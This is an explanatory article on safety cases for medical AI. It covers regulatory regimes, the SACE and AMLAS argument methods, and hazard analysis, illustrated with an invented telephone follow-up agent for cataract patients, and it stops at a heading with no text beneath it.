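# Safety cases for AI systems in healthcare and other high-stakes settings

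## What a safety case is and who must write one for medical AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given operating environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator, a customer or an internal reviewer examines it. The definition comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56, but the practice is older. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates its adoption by the UK nuclear industry to 1965. Reviewers expect more detail for more critical or novel systems.

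Manufacturers and hospitals already keep several documents that resemble a safety case. A test report records how a system performed on a set of examples, such as the share of fractures it found on 5,000 X-rays. It does not cover what happens to the patients whose fractures the system missed. A risk register lists what could go wrong, usually with a rating and some countermeasures for each entry. A certificate records an outside body's finding that a product conforms to a set of rules. A safety case can draw on all of these. It adds the reasoning that leads from them to the conclusion that the system is safe enough for a specific use, set out so that a reader can find any weak step.

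That reasoning often stays unwritten when an organisation simply follows a standard. Standards prescribe activities on the assumption that a more rigorous process yields a safer system, but an organisation can complete every activity without explaining how it dealt with a particular danger. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* (Despotou, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) makes this point from a trial in which the team wrote a skeleton safety case for the IT behind a hospital emergency service. They reported that building the argument helped them identify gaps in their evidence and assign each safety task to an owner. Their evaluation rests on their own experience with one service and does not measure the benefit.

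### Hazard, risk and "acceptably safe"

The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, can illustrate the basic terms. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each four-hour window of a patient's stay, it uses 48 features of the electronic patient record to suggest doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Some fluid losses are never recorded, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) warns that the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who a clinician can see already has too much.

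Such a recommendation is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. This is the usual definition in medical device regulation and appears, for example, in *Risk Management Activities*, a set of training slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Because severity counts as well as probability, a frequent fault that delays a screen by two seconds may carry less risk than a rare one that doubles a dose.

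A risk control is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or its consequences less severe. Controls can be technical (a software check on the dose), procedural (a nurse's review before giving the drug) or organisational (regular training), and either the manufacturer or the hospital can be responsible for them. Despotou and colleagues describe three controls on prescribing errors: guidance for the prescriber, an electronic alert, and a review by another clinician. An error can reach the patient only if all three fail.

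The strength of such a chain depends on whether its links fail independently. Suppose one prescription in 100 is wrong, the alert misses one error in ten, and the reviewer also misses one in ten. If the two misses are unrelated, an error gets through in one prescription in 10,000. If the reviewer relies on the alert and approves whatever it doesn't flag, an error gets through in one in 1,000. The hazard log would list the same two controls in both cases, and only an argument about how people use them would show the difference.

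Residual risk is the risk that remains after all controls are in place. "Acceptably safe" means that the people accountable for the system judge the residual risk tolerable for the stated use. In British practice, they are commonly expected to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that further reduction would take far more money or effort than it is worth. No test result can replace this judgement. How to make it for clinical AI is still unsettled, and Habli and colleagues call for some consensus on how much loss of human control, and how much uncertainty, is acceptable before a system goes into use.

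### Writing the argument down

Authors can write a safety case in ordinary prose, but long prose arguments are hard to check. Researchers at the University of York therefore developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s, a diagram notation that links claims, the strategies that split them, their context and assumptions, and the evidence. GSN's word for a claim is "goal", and its word for an item of evidence is "solution". An invented argument for a sepsis dosing system might run as follows:

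1. Goal: the system is acceptably safe for advising on fluid doses in the adult intensive care unit of one named hospital.
2. Context and assumption: the system only advises, and a doctor who has examined the patient within the past four hours approves every dose.
3. Strategy: argue separately for each hazard in the unit's hazard log that its residual risk is acceptable.
4. Solution: for the hazard of excess fluid, the results of a two-month trial in which the system ran silently and doctors marked every dose they would have refused.

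A full diagram would place a sub-goal for each hazard between the strategy and the evidence, and would continue downwards until every branch ended in a solution. A reviewer can challenge each line on different grounds. The hazard log may be incomplete, so that the strategy covers too little. Doctors on a night shift may approve doses without examining anyone, which would make the assumption false and the trial results much weaker evidence. The trial itself may have included too few patients with fluid overload. The diagram makes these questions easier to find, but the argument can still be poor even if the diagram is tidy.

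### England's two standards

England is unusual in requiring safety cases for much of its health software from both the manufacturers and the organisations that use it. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy and use them, including hospital trusts, general practices and social care providers. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the health service introduced the standards in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018.

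The two standards have much the same structure. Both require a hazard log, which records the hazards, their possible clinical effects, the controls and a final assessment of risk. They also require a clinical safety case, which presents the argument that the system is safe for release. A clinical safety officer oversees the work. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, a guide for general practices, specifies that this officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management.

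The manufacturer analyses the product and must give the deploying organisation its clinical safety case report, including any "transferred" controls. These are measures that the manufacturer relies on but only the deployer can carry out, such as staff training. The deployer then assesses the product in its own setting. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) lists examples of local risks, including changes to workflow, user training and integration with other systems. This assessment produces a deployment safety case, which covers one system as installed in one organisation's workflow. The deployer cannot pass this duty to a national body. During the COVID-19 pandemic, national teams assessed the risks of some online triage tools for general practice, but each practice remained responsible for operating its tool safely.

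The standards do not cover all medical AI. They exclude software embedded in a physical device, such as an insulin pump. They cover software that is itself a medical device only if it sits within a health IT system or forms part of one. Shahidipour gives the example of a drug interaction checker inside an electronic prescribing system. The standards exclude stand-alone device software even when an NHS hospital uses it, so a stand-alone AI diagnostic product can enter clinical use without a safety case under either standard.

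The standards are also less legally binding than the word "mandatory", which NHS guidance regularly uses, suggests. Health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" them. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. A change in force since July 2025 replaced that phrase with "must comply", and another, in force since February 2026, allows the duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England says the stronger powers do not apply to the 2018 versions of the standards and are likely to take effect through future revisions.

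NHS England is revising the standards. It held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. Every group wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and identified gaps in them, including AI governance, interactions between complex systems, and modern software development, in which suppliers change a product continuously. Participants also considered the current enforcement mechanisms insufficient. NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It has promised a response report with a proposed approach to revision, but appears not to have published it as of early December 2026. Until new versions arrive, organisations deploying AI are working with standards written before ambient voice tools and language models were used in clinics.

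### Regimes that require risk management but no safety case

Most medical AI worldwide reaches patients under rules that require manufacturers to manage risk, but not to argue in a single reviewable document that the product is safe. The common foundation of these rules is ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices. Manufacturers following it identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and disclose those that remain. The standard covers risks to users and the environment as well as to patients, which makes it broader in that respect than the English standards.

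The biggest difference between ISO 14971 and the English approach is what the hospital sees. A manufacturer's ISO 14971 file is proprietary. The manufacturer must disclose residual risks in the instructions, manual or labelling, but need not share the analysis behind them. For this reason, Shahidipour advises suppliers who have completed ISO 14971 to prepare a separate clinical safety case wherever DCB0129 applies. A hospital that receives only a list of residual risks will struggle to judge whether the manufacturer's assumptions hold on its own wards.

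In the United States, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most came through the 510(k) pathway for moderate-risk devices, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and performance to one already legally on the market. This comparison can succeed without any explicit argument about hazards in a particular clinic. Manufacturers must still manage risk under the FDA's quality system rules, which took their present form on 2 February 2026. NSF's *What the QMSR Town Hall Clarified About Risk, Design and Inspections* reports that the agency has confirmed those rules do not make ISO 14971 itself compulsory.

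Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into the bloodstream, are an exception. The FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommended that manufacturers present their safety information as a "safety assurance case". Under the guidance, as quoted in Chapman's *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (2015), the argument should be proportionate to the pump's potential risk, its complexity and the familiarity of the hazards. The FDA therefore has experience reviewing safety cases for devices, but it has not extended the recommendation to AI devices in general.

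Generative AI may change the American approach. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it. In August the agency published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate such devices, with comments due by 19 October. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the evaluation would apply to the final user-facing device as configured for real-world use, not to the foundation model alone. This would bring the review closer to the conditions of use, but the FDA would still be reviewing the manufacturer's product.

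The European Union's AI Act adds a second layer of rules to its existing device regulations. It requires risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight, among other duties, for "high-risk" AI systems. A political agreement of May 2026 settled that these include AI-enabled medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The same package of amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Manufacturers will then have to produce the components of a safety case, but the Act will not require them to combine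 those components into one argument.

### What product approval leaves open

Regulatory approval does not establish that a product is safe in a particular hospital, because safety there also depends on the hospital's patients, equipment, staffing and other software, which the regulator did not examine. An approval may also rest on little evidence about patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device with FDA clearance or approval up to December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The other devices are not necessarily unsafe, and many will have passed accuracy tests on stored data, but a hospital can rarely point to an outcome trial in place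 of its own assessment.

The clinician's role is another reason. Manufacturers often present a tool as advisory, with a doctor making the final decision. Habli and colleagues argue that this puts the doctor in a dilemma, because forming an independent opinion each time removes most of the tool's value, but a doctor who accepts the advice blindly is no longer a safeguard. In their view, nobody can assure the tool in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician. Clinicians' behaviour depends on workload and local habits, which differ between hospitals that use identical software.

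Conditions also change after installation. The American scheme evaluates a device at one point in time, although since 2022 US law has let manufacturers agree certain future modifications with the FDA in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". These plans cover changes to the device but not changes in the hospital, such as reorganised night shifts or staff coming to rely on a tool they used to double-check. Habli and colleagues conclude that a safety case for clinical AI has to be dynamic, with its authors updating it from data on actual use.

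A deployment safety case can draw on the following kinds of evidence:

- the manufacturer's own safety case or risk file, where the hospital can obtain it
- hazard analyses of the clinical workflow, with the staff who do the work taking part
- records of how developers chose the training and test data
- results from simulation and from tests on stored or local cases
- experiments in which clinicians use the system and researchers measure the errors they catch and miss
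- monitoring data and incident reports from live use
- experience with comparable safeguards in other sectors

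## Structuring the argument and defining the operating context

Before using such evidence, a manufacturer or hospital must decide which claims the evidence has to support and under what conditions those claims hold. The main published method for making these decisions is SACE, which the University of York first issued in 2022. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out version 1.1. The method applies to systems that can make decisions without direct human control, and most of its examples are robots and vehicles. For each part of the safety case, it provides a set of activities, the documents they should produce, and an argument pattern, which is a reusable template that the team fills in for its own system.

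SACE supplements an ordinary system safety process. It covers a team's work on a single system before deployment, but not monitoring in live use, groups of cooperating systems, or legal and ethical questions.

### The top-level argument

The top claim in a SACE argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it. The first is that the system is safe inside its operating context, meaning the autonomous functions, conditions and scenarios for which its developers claim safety. The second is that the system remains safe outside that context, whether a person has taken control as planned or conditions have changed unexpectedly.

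Developers can overlook the claim about how a system behaves outside its operating context, since tests usually reproduce the intended conditions. Suppose a sepsis dosing adviser has a strong record in adults, and a doctor consults it for a 14-year-old. The adult record doesn't show whether its advice would be safe for that patient. The safety case has to explain what the system does in this situation, for example that it checks the date of birth and does not suggest a dose.

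The team argues that it has dealt with every hazardous scenario it identified for operation inside the context. It writes a "safe operating concept", which specifies the requirements and constraints that will keep those scenarios from causing harm, and then shows that the design satisfies it. The argument works down from the whole system to its subsystems. At each level, the team provides evidence that a safety requirement is met, breaks the requirement into more detailed ones for the level below, or does both. It must also show that its design choices have not introduced new, unmanaged failures.

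Much of the argument depends on documents such as the list of hazardous scenarios, and a reviewer may reasonably ask why they should trust it. SACE diagrams mark each place where the argument relies on such a document with a small black square, called an assurance claim point. Each square stands for a separate argument for confidence in the document. For the list of scenarios, that argument covers who compiled it, how they checked it and what they might have missed. Many of the SACE patterns are arguments of this kind.

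Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and they treat it as an input instead of supplying one. They point out that people may not tolerate the same risk from an autonomous system as from a person doing the same job, so matching human performance may not make a system sufficiently safe. Clinical AI has no settled definition yet, so a developer could complete every stage and still lack the criterion that the top claim depends on.

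The eight stages are:

1. operating context assurance
2. hazardous scenarios identification
3. safe operating concept assurance
4. safety requirements assurance
5. design assurance
6. hazardous failures management
7. out-of-context operation assurance
8. verification assurance

Teams repeat stages as they learn more. For example, if a design decision at stage 5 reveals a hazard they missed at stage 2, they return to stage 2 and rework the requirements that followed from it.

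### Stage 1, step by step

Developers first define the system's autonomous capabilities, which may be only part of what the system does. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries small packages around an office. The robot cannot load or unload packages, so the definition makes a person responsible for loading them safely. Where a person must watch the system and intervene, developers also have to record how the two share responsibility. In a hospital, software that drafts a discharge letter for a doctor to sign has different capabilities from software that sends the letter, even if both use the same model.

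The second step is to define and validate the operational domain model, an explicit description of the conditions in which the system may act autonomously. Makers of self-driving cars call it the operational design domain. Other people can check the developer's assumptions about when, where and among whom the system will work only if they are written down. The model also means that the team has to demonstrate safe autonomous behaviour only within the conditions it describes. Those conditions can include what the system is permitted to do as well as physical circumstances. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, describes a robot that could physically cross a crowded hospital corridor, although hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours.

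It is hard to choose how much detail to include in a domain model. An office robot's model might list "doors", but some laser sensors cannot detect a translucent door, so the model needs to specify the material too. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults, because the differences between them affect whether the bus can operate safely. But with too much detail, there are soon more combinations than anyone can analyse. Eight elements with four settings each give 65,536 combinations. A distinction is worth including if it changes what the system must do to stay safe, though the team may not know whether it does until later in the design.

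In healthcare, written procedures are an unreliable guide to what belongs in the model of the operating context. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous infusions in intensive care, where the standard procedure required nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug. But in emergencies, nurses sometimes had to start on a doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription afterwards. A developer who relied on the procedure could build a system that withholds an urgent drug until the prescription is written.

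The third step is to define and validate the operating scenarios. A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot in a corridor that staff also use. A scenario is a sequence of scenes connected by actions and events, such as the robot and a member of staff approaching the same blind corner from opposite directions. A complex open environment has too many scenarios to list, so the team will miss some that fall inside the domain. These need particular attention because the team claims that the system is safe in them but has never assessed them. Hawkins and colleagues recommend review by a range of experienced people, simulations to help reviewers understand each scenario correctly, and comparison with data from systems already in operation.

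Finally, the team fills in the argument pattern. Its main claim is that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. Three claims support it:

- The domain model includes every element that could affect whether the system performs its functions safely.
- It describes each element in appropriate detail.
- The team has completely and correctly identified the relevant scenarios.

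The evidence is the domain model and two validation reports, one on the model and one on the scenarios. There is some tension here, because the same guidance accepts that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, for example. Elsewhere it asks for "sufficiently complete" scenarios, a more realistic standard. A reviewer who finds the stronger wording in a safety case should ask how the team searched for omissions and when it decided to stop.

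### An invented example: telephone calls after cataract surgery

The following example is invented but borrows from Dora, a real system made by the UK company Ufonia that telephones patients after cataract surgery. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes Dora's current English version as a rule-based dialogue. In a planned trial in ten languages, a large language model will conduct the conversation, but a fixed algorithm will still classify the result and a clinician will still review it. The invented agent has a similar design.

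An eye clinic uses the agent to call patients three to four weeks after surgery. Its autonomous capabilities are to:

- place the call and confirm the patient's name and date of birth
- ask about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of view)
- answer questions from a leaflet that the clinic has approved
- write a summary that codes each symptom as present, absent or unclear

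A conventional program then applies fixed rules to these codes and marks the call "no concern" or "review". A nurse reads every summary by the end of the next working day and decides what to do. The agent is not allowed to diagnose, change a prescription or discharge anyone.

The definition of capabilities also has to state that the agent can find only problems that patients notice. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, compared a Dutch version of Dora with clinic examinations four weeks after surgery. Three of 98 patients had no symptoms but had inflammation that clinicians could see only with a slit lamp, a microscope for examining the eye. The clinic has to keep the examination or argue that the residual risk of dropping it is acceptable. Adding a condition to the domain model would not solve the problem,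 because nobody can tell over the telephone which patients have a complication without symptoms.

The domain model might contain these eight elements:

| Element | Inside the domain | What a vaguer entry would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Uncomplicated cataract surgery 21 to 28 days ago | Cataract surgery combined with a glaucoma or retinal operation |
| Other eye disease | None that requires a face-to-face check | The difference between mild, stable disease and serious disease |
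| Eye | Operated eye and other eye, recorded separately | A new problem in the eye that had no surgery |
| Language | Patient can describe symptoms in English without help | Patients who manage everyday English but cannot describe a visual disturbance |
| Hearing | Patient can follow a telephone conversation, with a hearing aid if needed | Patients who hear well face to face but poorly by telephone |
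| Memory and understanding | Patient can recall and report recent symptoms | Temporary confusion in someone with no relevant diagnosis |
| Who answers the phone | The patient, speaking for themselves | A relative who knows the patient's date of birth |
| Clinic cover | A nurse is available to take over an urgent call | Public holidays and staff sickness |

Several rows reflect the Dutch study, which excluded patients who had serious eye disease, combined operations, or significant hearing or cognitive impairment, or who did not speak Dutch. The researchers could check these conditions before enrolling anyone. A clinic that uses the agent in routine care needs its own way to check each row before or during the call, and some rows will be harder to check than others. For example, the surgical record should show the type of operation, but it may not show how well the patient hears on the telephone.

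In the first of two scenarios, the call stays inside the domain. The agent asks about floaters and the patient mentions "a few specks", but traffic noise garbles the answer. When the agent repeats the question, the patient decides the specks are too minor to mention twice and says no, so the agent records floaters as absent. New floaters can be a sign of a torn retina, which needs prompt treatment. Wanten and colleagues observed a similar failure in two patients, who both answered no after Dora missed their first report of floaters and asked again.

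In the second scenario, the patient's daughter answers and gives her mother's name and date of birth. After two questions, she explains that her mother speaks little English and that she has been answering for her. The call was outside the domain from the start, but the agent had no sign of this until the daughter explained. Its record now contains two symptom codes based on what the daughter believes. This situation is realistic, since the seven Turkish-speaking adults whom Sevgi and colleagues consulted described relying on relatives, mainly their adult children, to translate for them.

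To validate the scenarios, the clinic could ask nurses, interpreters and patients with hearing loss to review them. It could then compare the scenarios with recordings of earlier follow-up calls to estimate roughly how much the list omits. Even if 1,000 representative calls all fit the listed scenarios, the true rate of calls that don't fit could still be about three per 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a service that makes 10,000 calls a year, that would be up to 30 calls a year outside the listed scenarios.

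### Can anyone specify an open world?

One objection is that eight rows and a list of scenarios cannot cover everything patients might say on the telephone. Osborne and Hawkins largely accept this point in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, writing that a complete definition of the operating context may be intractable in an open environment. They also argue that the definition matters more for autonomous systems than for traditional ones, where a human operator can respond to surprises.

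Osborne and Hawkins propose starting with a minimal description of the operating context and adding detail only when a safety analysis shows that it matters. They reject cataloguing everything the system could conceivably encounter, down to the colour and texture of each object, because most of the detail would have no effect on safety and developers might build expensive features to handle it. The team works in a spiral, repeating the same steps for each design decision: it makes the decision, updates the description, analyses the safety of the result, and revises the requirements. At each turn it considers capabilities, domain and scenarios together, since a change to one may affect the others.

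The team tried the approach on delivery robots in a university building. The first domain model contained little more than rooms, corridors, walls, floors and doors, with stairways and toilets off limits. A safety analysis indicated that some static objects might be hard for the available sensors to detect. After choosing its sensors, the team added three such objects to the model: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. Laboratory tests under different lighting showed that no single sensor could detect all three in every condition. The team therefore required a minimum set of working sensors in the dark and identified combinations of lighting and sensor failure that would put the robot outside its domain.

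The clinic could develop its table in the same way. The first version might list only "patient", "telephone" and "clinic". When analysing a wrong answer about floaters, the team would ask who gave the answer, in what language and about which eye, and would add a row for each question. The team might add a row for the patient's accent only after tests showed that the speech recogniser handled some accents badly.

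This makes the description manageable but relies more on the analysis. Osborne and Hawkins say that the model needs only as much detail as the analysis requires, but that the analysis must always be complete. In an open world, a complete analysis is as hard to achieve as a complete description. For example, a team that never thinks of relatives answering the telephone will not add a row for them. Osborne and Hawkins had applied the approach to only one system, with models they built by hand, and they acknowledge that it is not yet integrated with normal safety engineering.

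Some scenarios will therefore remain unforeseen whatever the team does. Hawkins and colleagues cite this as one reason why autonomous systems need resilience, the ability to adapt safely to unplanned events. For the cataract agent, a simple form of resilience would be to send any call it cannot interpret to a nurse, though this would create extra work for staff. In the Dutch study, the system marked a call as a potential concern if it lacked information or could not answer the patient's question, and its other thresholds were also cautious. One week after surgery, it flagged 51 of 87 patients, while clinicians who telephoned the same patients found a concern in only one.

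### The argument for a machine-learning component

SACE covers the system and its subsystems but not the development of individual components. For components that use machine learning, the York researchers wrote a companion method called AMLAS. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. The main claim of an AMLAS argument is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The argument pattern explicitly assumes that the system-level work identified those requirements correctly, so even a faultless AMLAS argument will not reveal something the hazard analysis missed.

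Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that must recognise stop signs. They begin with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which a team might set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They combine this with the number of signs the car will meet, the number of images its camera takes of each, and the distance it needs to brake. The component must therefore detect a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it. It must also keep false detections below 1% per image and errors in the sign's position within 1.2 metres.

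The team next expresses these requirements in terms that machine-learning engineers can test. In the example, the component must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false detections and errors of location. A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the component meets the original three requirements, so the team has to use its own images to show that it does. The 95% figure also needs care. Fog or an overhanging branch can spoil one image after another, so the car may miss a sign in every image, which would almost never happen if misses were random.

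Under AMLAS, the team then checks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses images from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not apply on UK roads. A separate set of verification data, which the developers must not see, should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. If the finished model has to run in compressed form on the car's computer, the team repeats the tests there.

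The same reasoning can connect a clinical hazard to how a model is trained. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. Habli and colleagues report that a model trained to recommend sepsis treatment proposed a large change between consecutive doses in 35% of 2,160 cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who treated them. Researchers following AMLAS penalized such changes during training and gave the model information about the previous dose, and the rate fell to 8%. The model was tested on past cases, not in patients, and even after the correction it proposed large changes almost three times as often as the clinicians did.

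England's health service has published a supplement, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023. It interprets the "operating environment" as the clinical pathway and recommends that clinicians help to describe it, because they know how the work is done. It also cautions against treating high performance as proof of safety, since a model can score well overall while missing rare conditions that barely appear in its data. Manufacturers should not assume that historical data from the intended pathway are free of bias, because changes in staff, equipment and procedures affect the records. The manufacturer and the healthcare organisation should agree who will monitor the deployed model and who will manage changes to it.

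### Joining the arguments

The cataract agent needs more than SACE and AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with conventional machine learning, such as image classifiers, not large language models. Habli and colleagues propose the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", to connect the different arguments that such a product requires. They place an ethical argument at the top, supported by one or more system arguments, each of which rests on arguments about the models inside the system.

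For the cataract agent, the four parts might cover the following:

- The ethics argument addresses who benefits from the calls, who bears the risk, and whether the distribution is fair. Excluding patients who need an interpreter makes the agent safer but also denies them the service, and the clinic would have to defend that choice here.
- The system argument follows SACE and covers the whole service, including the nurse, the fixed rules and what happens when a call leaves the domain.
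- The purpose-specific model argument follows AMLAS and covers models built or adapted for this task, such as a speech recogniser tuned to older voices. It can also justify the mechanism that retrieves answers from the approved leaflet.
- The general-purpose model argument concerns the underlying language model. Its pattern requires the team to show, for each worrying capability, either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk.

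A purpose-specific argument can draw on a general-purpose one when a product adapts an existing model, but for many clinical products the general-purpose argument will give little support. Habli and colleagues observe that work on safety cases for general-purpose models has focused almost exclusively on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Evidence from that work does not show whether a model will recognise "a few specks" as floaters, so the clinic and the agent's manufacturer will need to produce their own evidence. Argument patterns for general-purpose models are also at an early stage and, as of 2025, had not received independent scrutiny.

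### Evidence for the methods themselves

A paper that proposes a method can show that the method is coherent. Readers can follow a SACE argument from its top claim to its evidence and check that each document has a purpose. They can also check whether a method includes an activity for each part of a system's development. AMLAS covers the stages up to deployment reasonably well, but its coverage is weaker afterwards.

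Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, compared AMLAS with practice at two manufacturers, holding three one-hour workshops with each. One made a tool to help read mammograms, and the other made a tool that predicted which patients were likely to need emergency care. Both companies already did much of what AMLAS requires, including testing on data that the model had not seen. However, they differed from it on a central point, because they largely inferred safety from performance scores instead of deriving the model's requirements explicitly from hazards in the wider system. The review also identified gaps in AMLAS, which did not specify where clinicians should take part, gave the deploying organisation no explicit role, and included too little on monitoring.

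These findings led to the NHS supplement. The University of York's *Safety Assurance FRamework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain (SAFR)*, a page about the project behind the review, reports the conclusion that healthcare needed additional guidance rather than a separate method. The evidence for this is limited because two companies cannot represent the industry, and the review's authors included a developer of AMLAS and employees of two health-AI companies.

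Applications to particular systems add evidence that teams can carry out the methods. Paterson and colleagues list uses of AMLAS in sepsis treatment, emergency braking for cars and wildfire detection by satellite, and they regard the braking study as independent. They also report that a team applied AMLAS to an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, but deployment revealed hazards that the original analysis had missed. In one, the system correctly found cancer but produced a map that marked too little of the affected tissue.

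Neither this work nor the SACE guidance shows that patients suffer fewer injuries when developers use the methods. That would require comparing outcomes in services that used the methods with outcomes in similar services that did not, and Paterson and colleagues report no such comparison. They describe their current evaluation as research case studies that will give qualitative insights into whether AMLAS is feasible and produces a clear safety case.

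## Hazard analysis in worked clinical cases

A safety case can only cover the hazards that have been identified. For example, the first hazard analysis of the prostate cancer system that Paterson and colleagues mention did not include the possibility of a tissue map marking too little of a tumour. The second and third stages of SACE involve finding hazards and turning them into requirements. Teams can also use the techniques SHARD and STPA to find hazards, and researchers have published applications of both to clinical AI.

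### From a decision to a requirement

Hawkins and colleagues describe every hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the relevant state of its environment, and the decision it makes. In one of their examples, an insulin pump is monitoring a patient, the patient's blood sugar rises, and the pump keeps the infusion rate unchanged. The description has to include the decision because the same rise in blood sugar may do no harm if the pump responds properly.

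The team looks for such scenarios by breaking each operating scenario into steps where the system has to either establish a fact, such as whether blood sugar is rising, or choose an action. For each choice, the team combines the available options with the real state and the system's belief about it. The pump can increase, decrease, maintain or stop the infusion, so with two real states (rising or not) and two possible beliefs, there are 16 combinations to assess. In some of the hazardous combinations, the system's belief is correct but its decision is wrong. In others, the system reacts to something that isn't there. For example, a self-driving car that falsely detects a cyclist on a roundabout may stop so abruptly that the car behind runs into it.

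At stage 3 the team writes the safe operating concept. It defines "sufficiently safe", sets safety requirements for the whole system and, where necessary, specifies a reduced operating domain, meaning tighter limits that apply after a fault or in other special conditions. For example, an insulin pump that loses its connection to the hospital's patient records might have to keep the infusion rate unchanged until the connection returns or a clinician intervenes.

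Ambiguous requirements are hard to test, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest sentence templates such as "If [unwanted event], then the [system] shall [response]". For the invented cataract call in which traffic noise garbles the answer about floaters, the requirement could be "If the agent cannot interpret an answer about a symptom, then it shall record the symptom as unclear, whatever the patient says when asked again." This would protect patients who play down a symptom the second time, but it would also send many healthy patients to the nurse for review. The team has to look for such side effects, as in the insulin pump example, where one requirement is that alarms must not unnecessarily distract intensive care nurses from their other tasks.

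Some requirements come from the service that uses the software. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned safety case for software that listens to emergency calls in Wales and alerts the operator to a possible cardiac arrest. The plan is to analyse hazards in the wider clinical system, refine the resulting requirements into requirements for the AI and its interface, and then test the system in simulation. Callers may speak Welsh, but there may be too few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train the software well, so the developer would need specific evidence that it can handle Welsh calls.

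### Guide words and control structures

SHARD is a variant of the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed for process plants. In a HAZOP, a team takes each flow on a drawing of the plant and uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to ask how it could deviate from what the designers intended. SHARD applies the same idea to flows of information, with five guide words. For the symptom codes that pass from the cataract agent to the fixed rules, a team might write:

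- **Omission:** no codes arrive, so the patient appears on nobody's list.
- **Commission:** codes arrive for a patient who never answered the telephone.
- **Early:** codes arrive before the patient has finished answering.
- **Late:** codes arrive after the nurse has finished the day's reviews.
- **Incorrect:** the codes show floaters as absent when the patient reported them.

The team then decides which deviations are plausible, what could cause them and what would happen to the patient.

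STPA starts with the outcomes that the team wants to prevent. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing which people and machines control what, and what feedback each of them receives.
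3. For each control action, ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to take it, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why the controller might do this.

In the cataract service, the nurse is a controller, and calling a patient back is a control action. Not calling back a patient with a torn retina would be unsafe. The nurse might not call because the summary lists floaters as absent and there is no quick way to hear the recording. The clinic could provide the missing feedback by adding a link to the recording.

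### The Paige prostate tool in an NHS hospital

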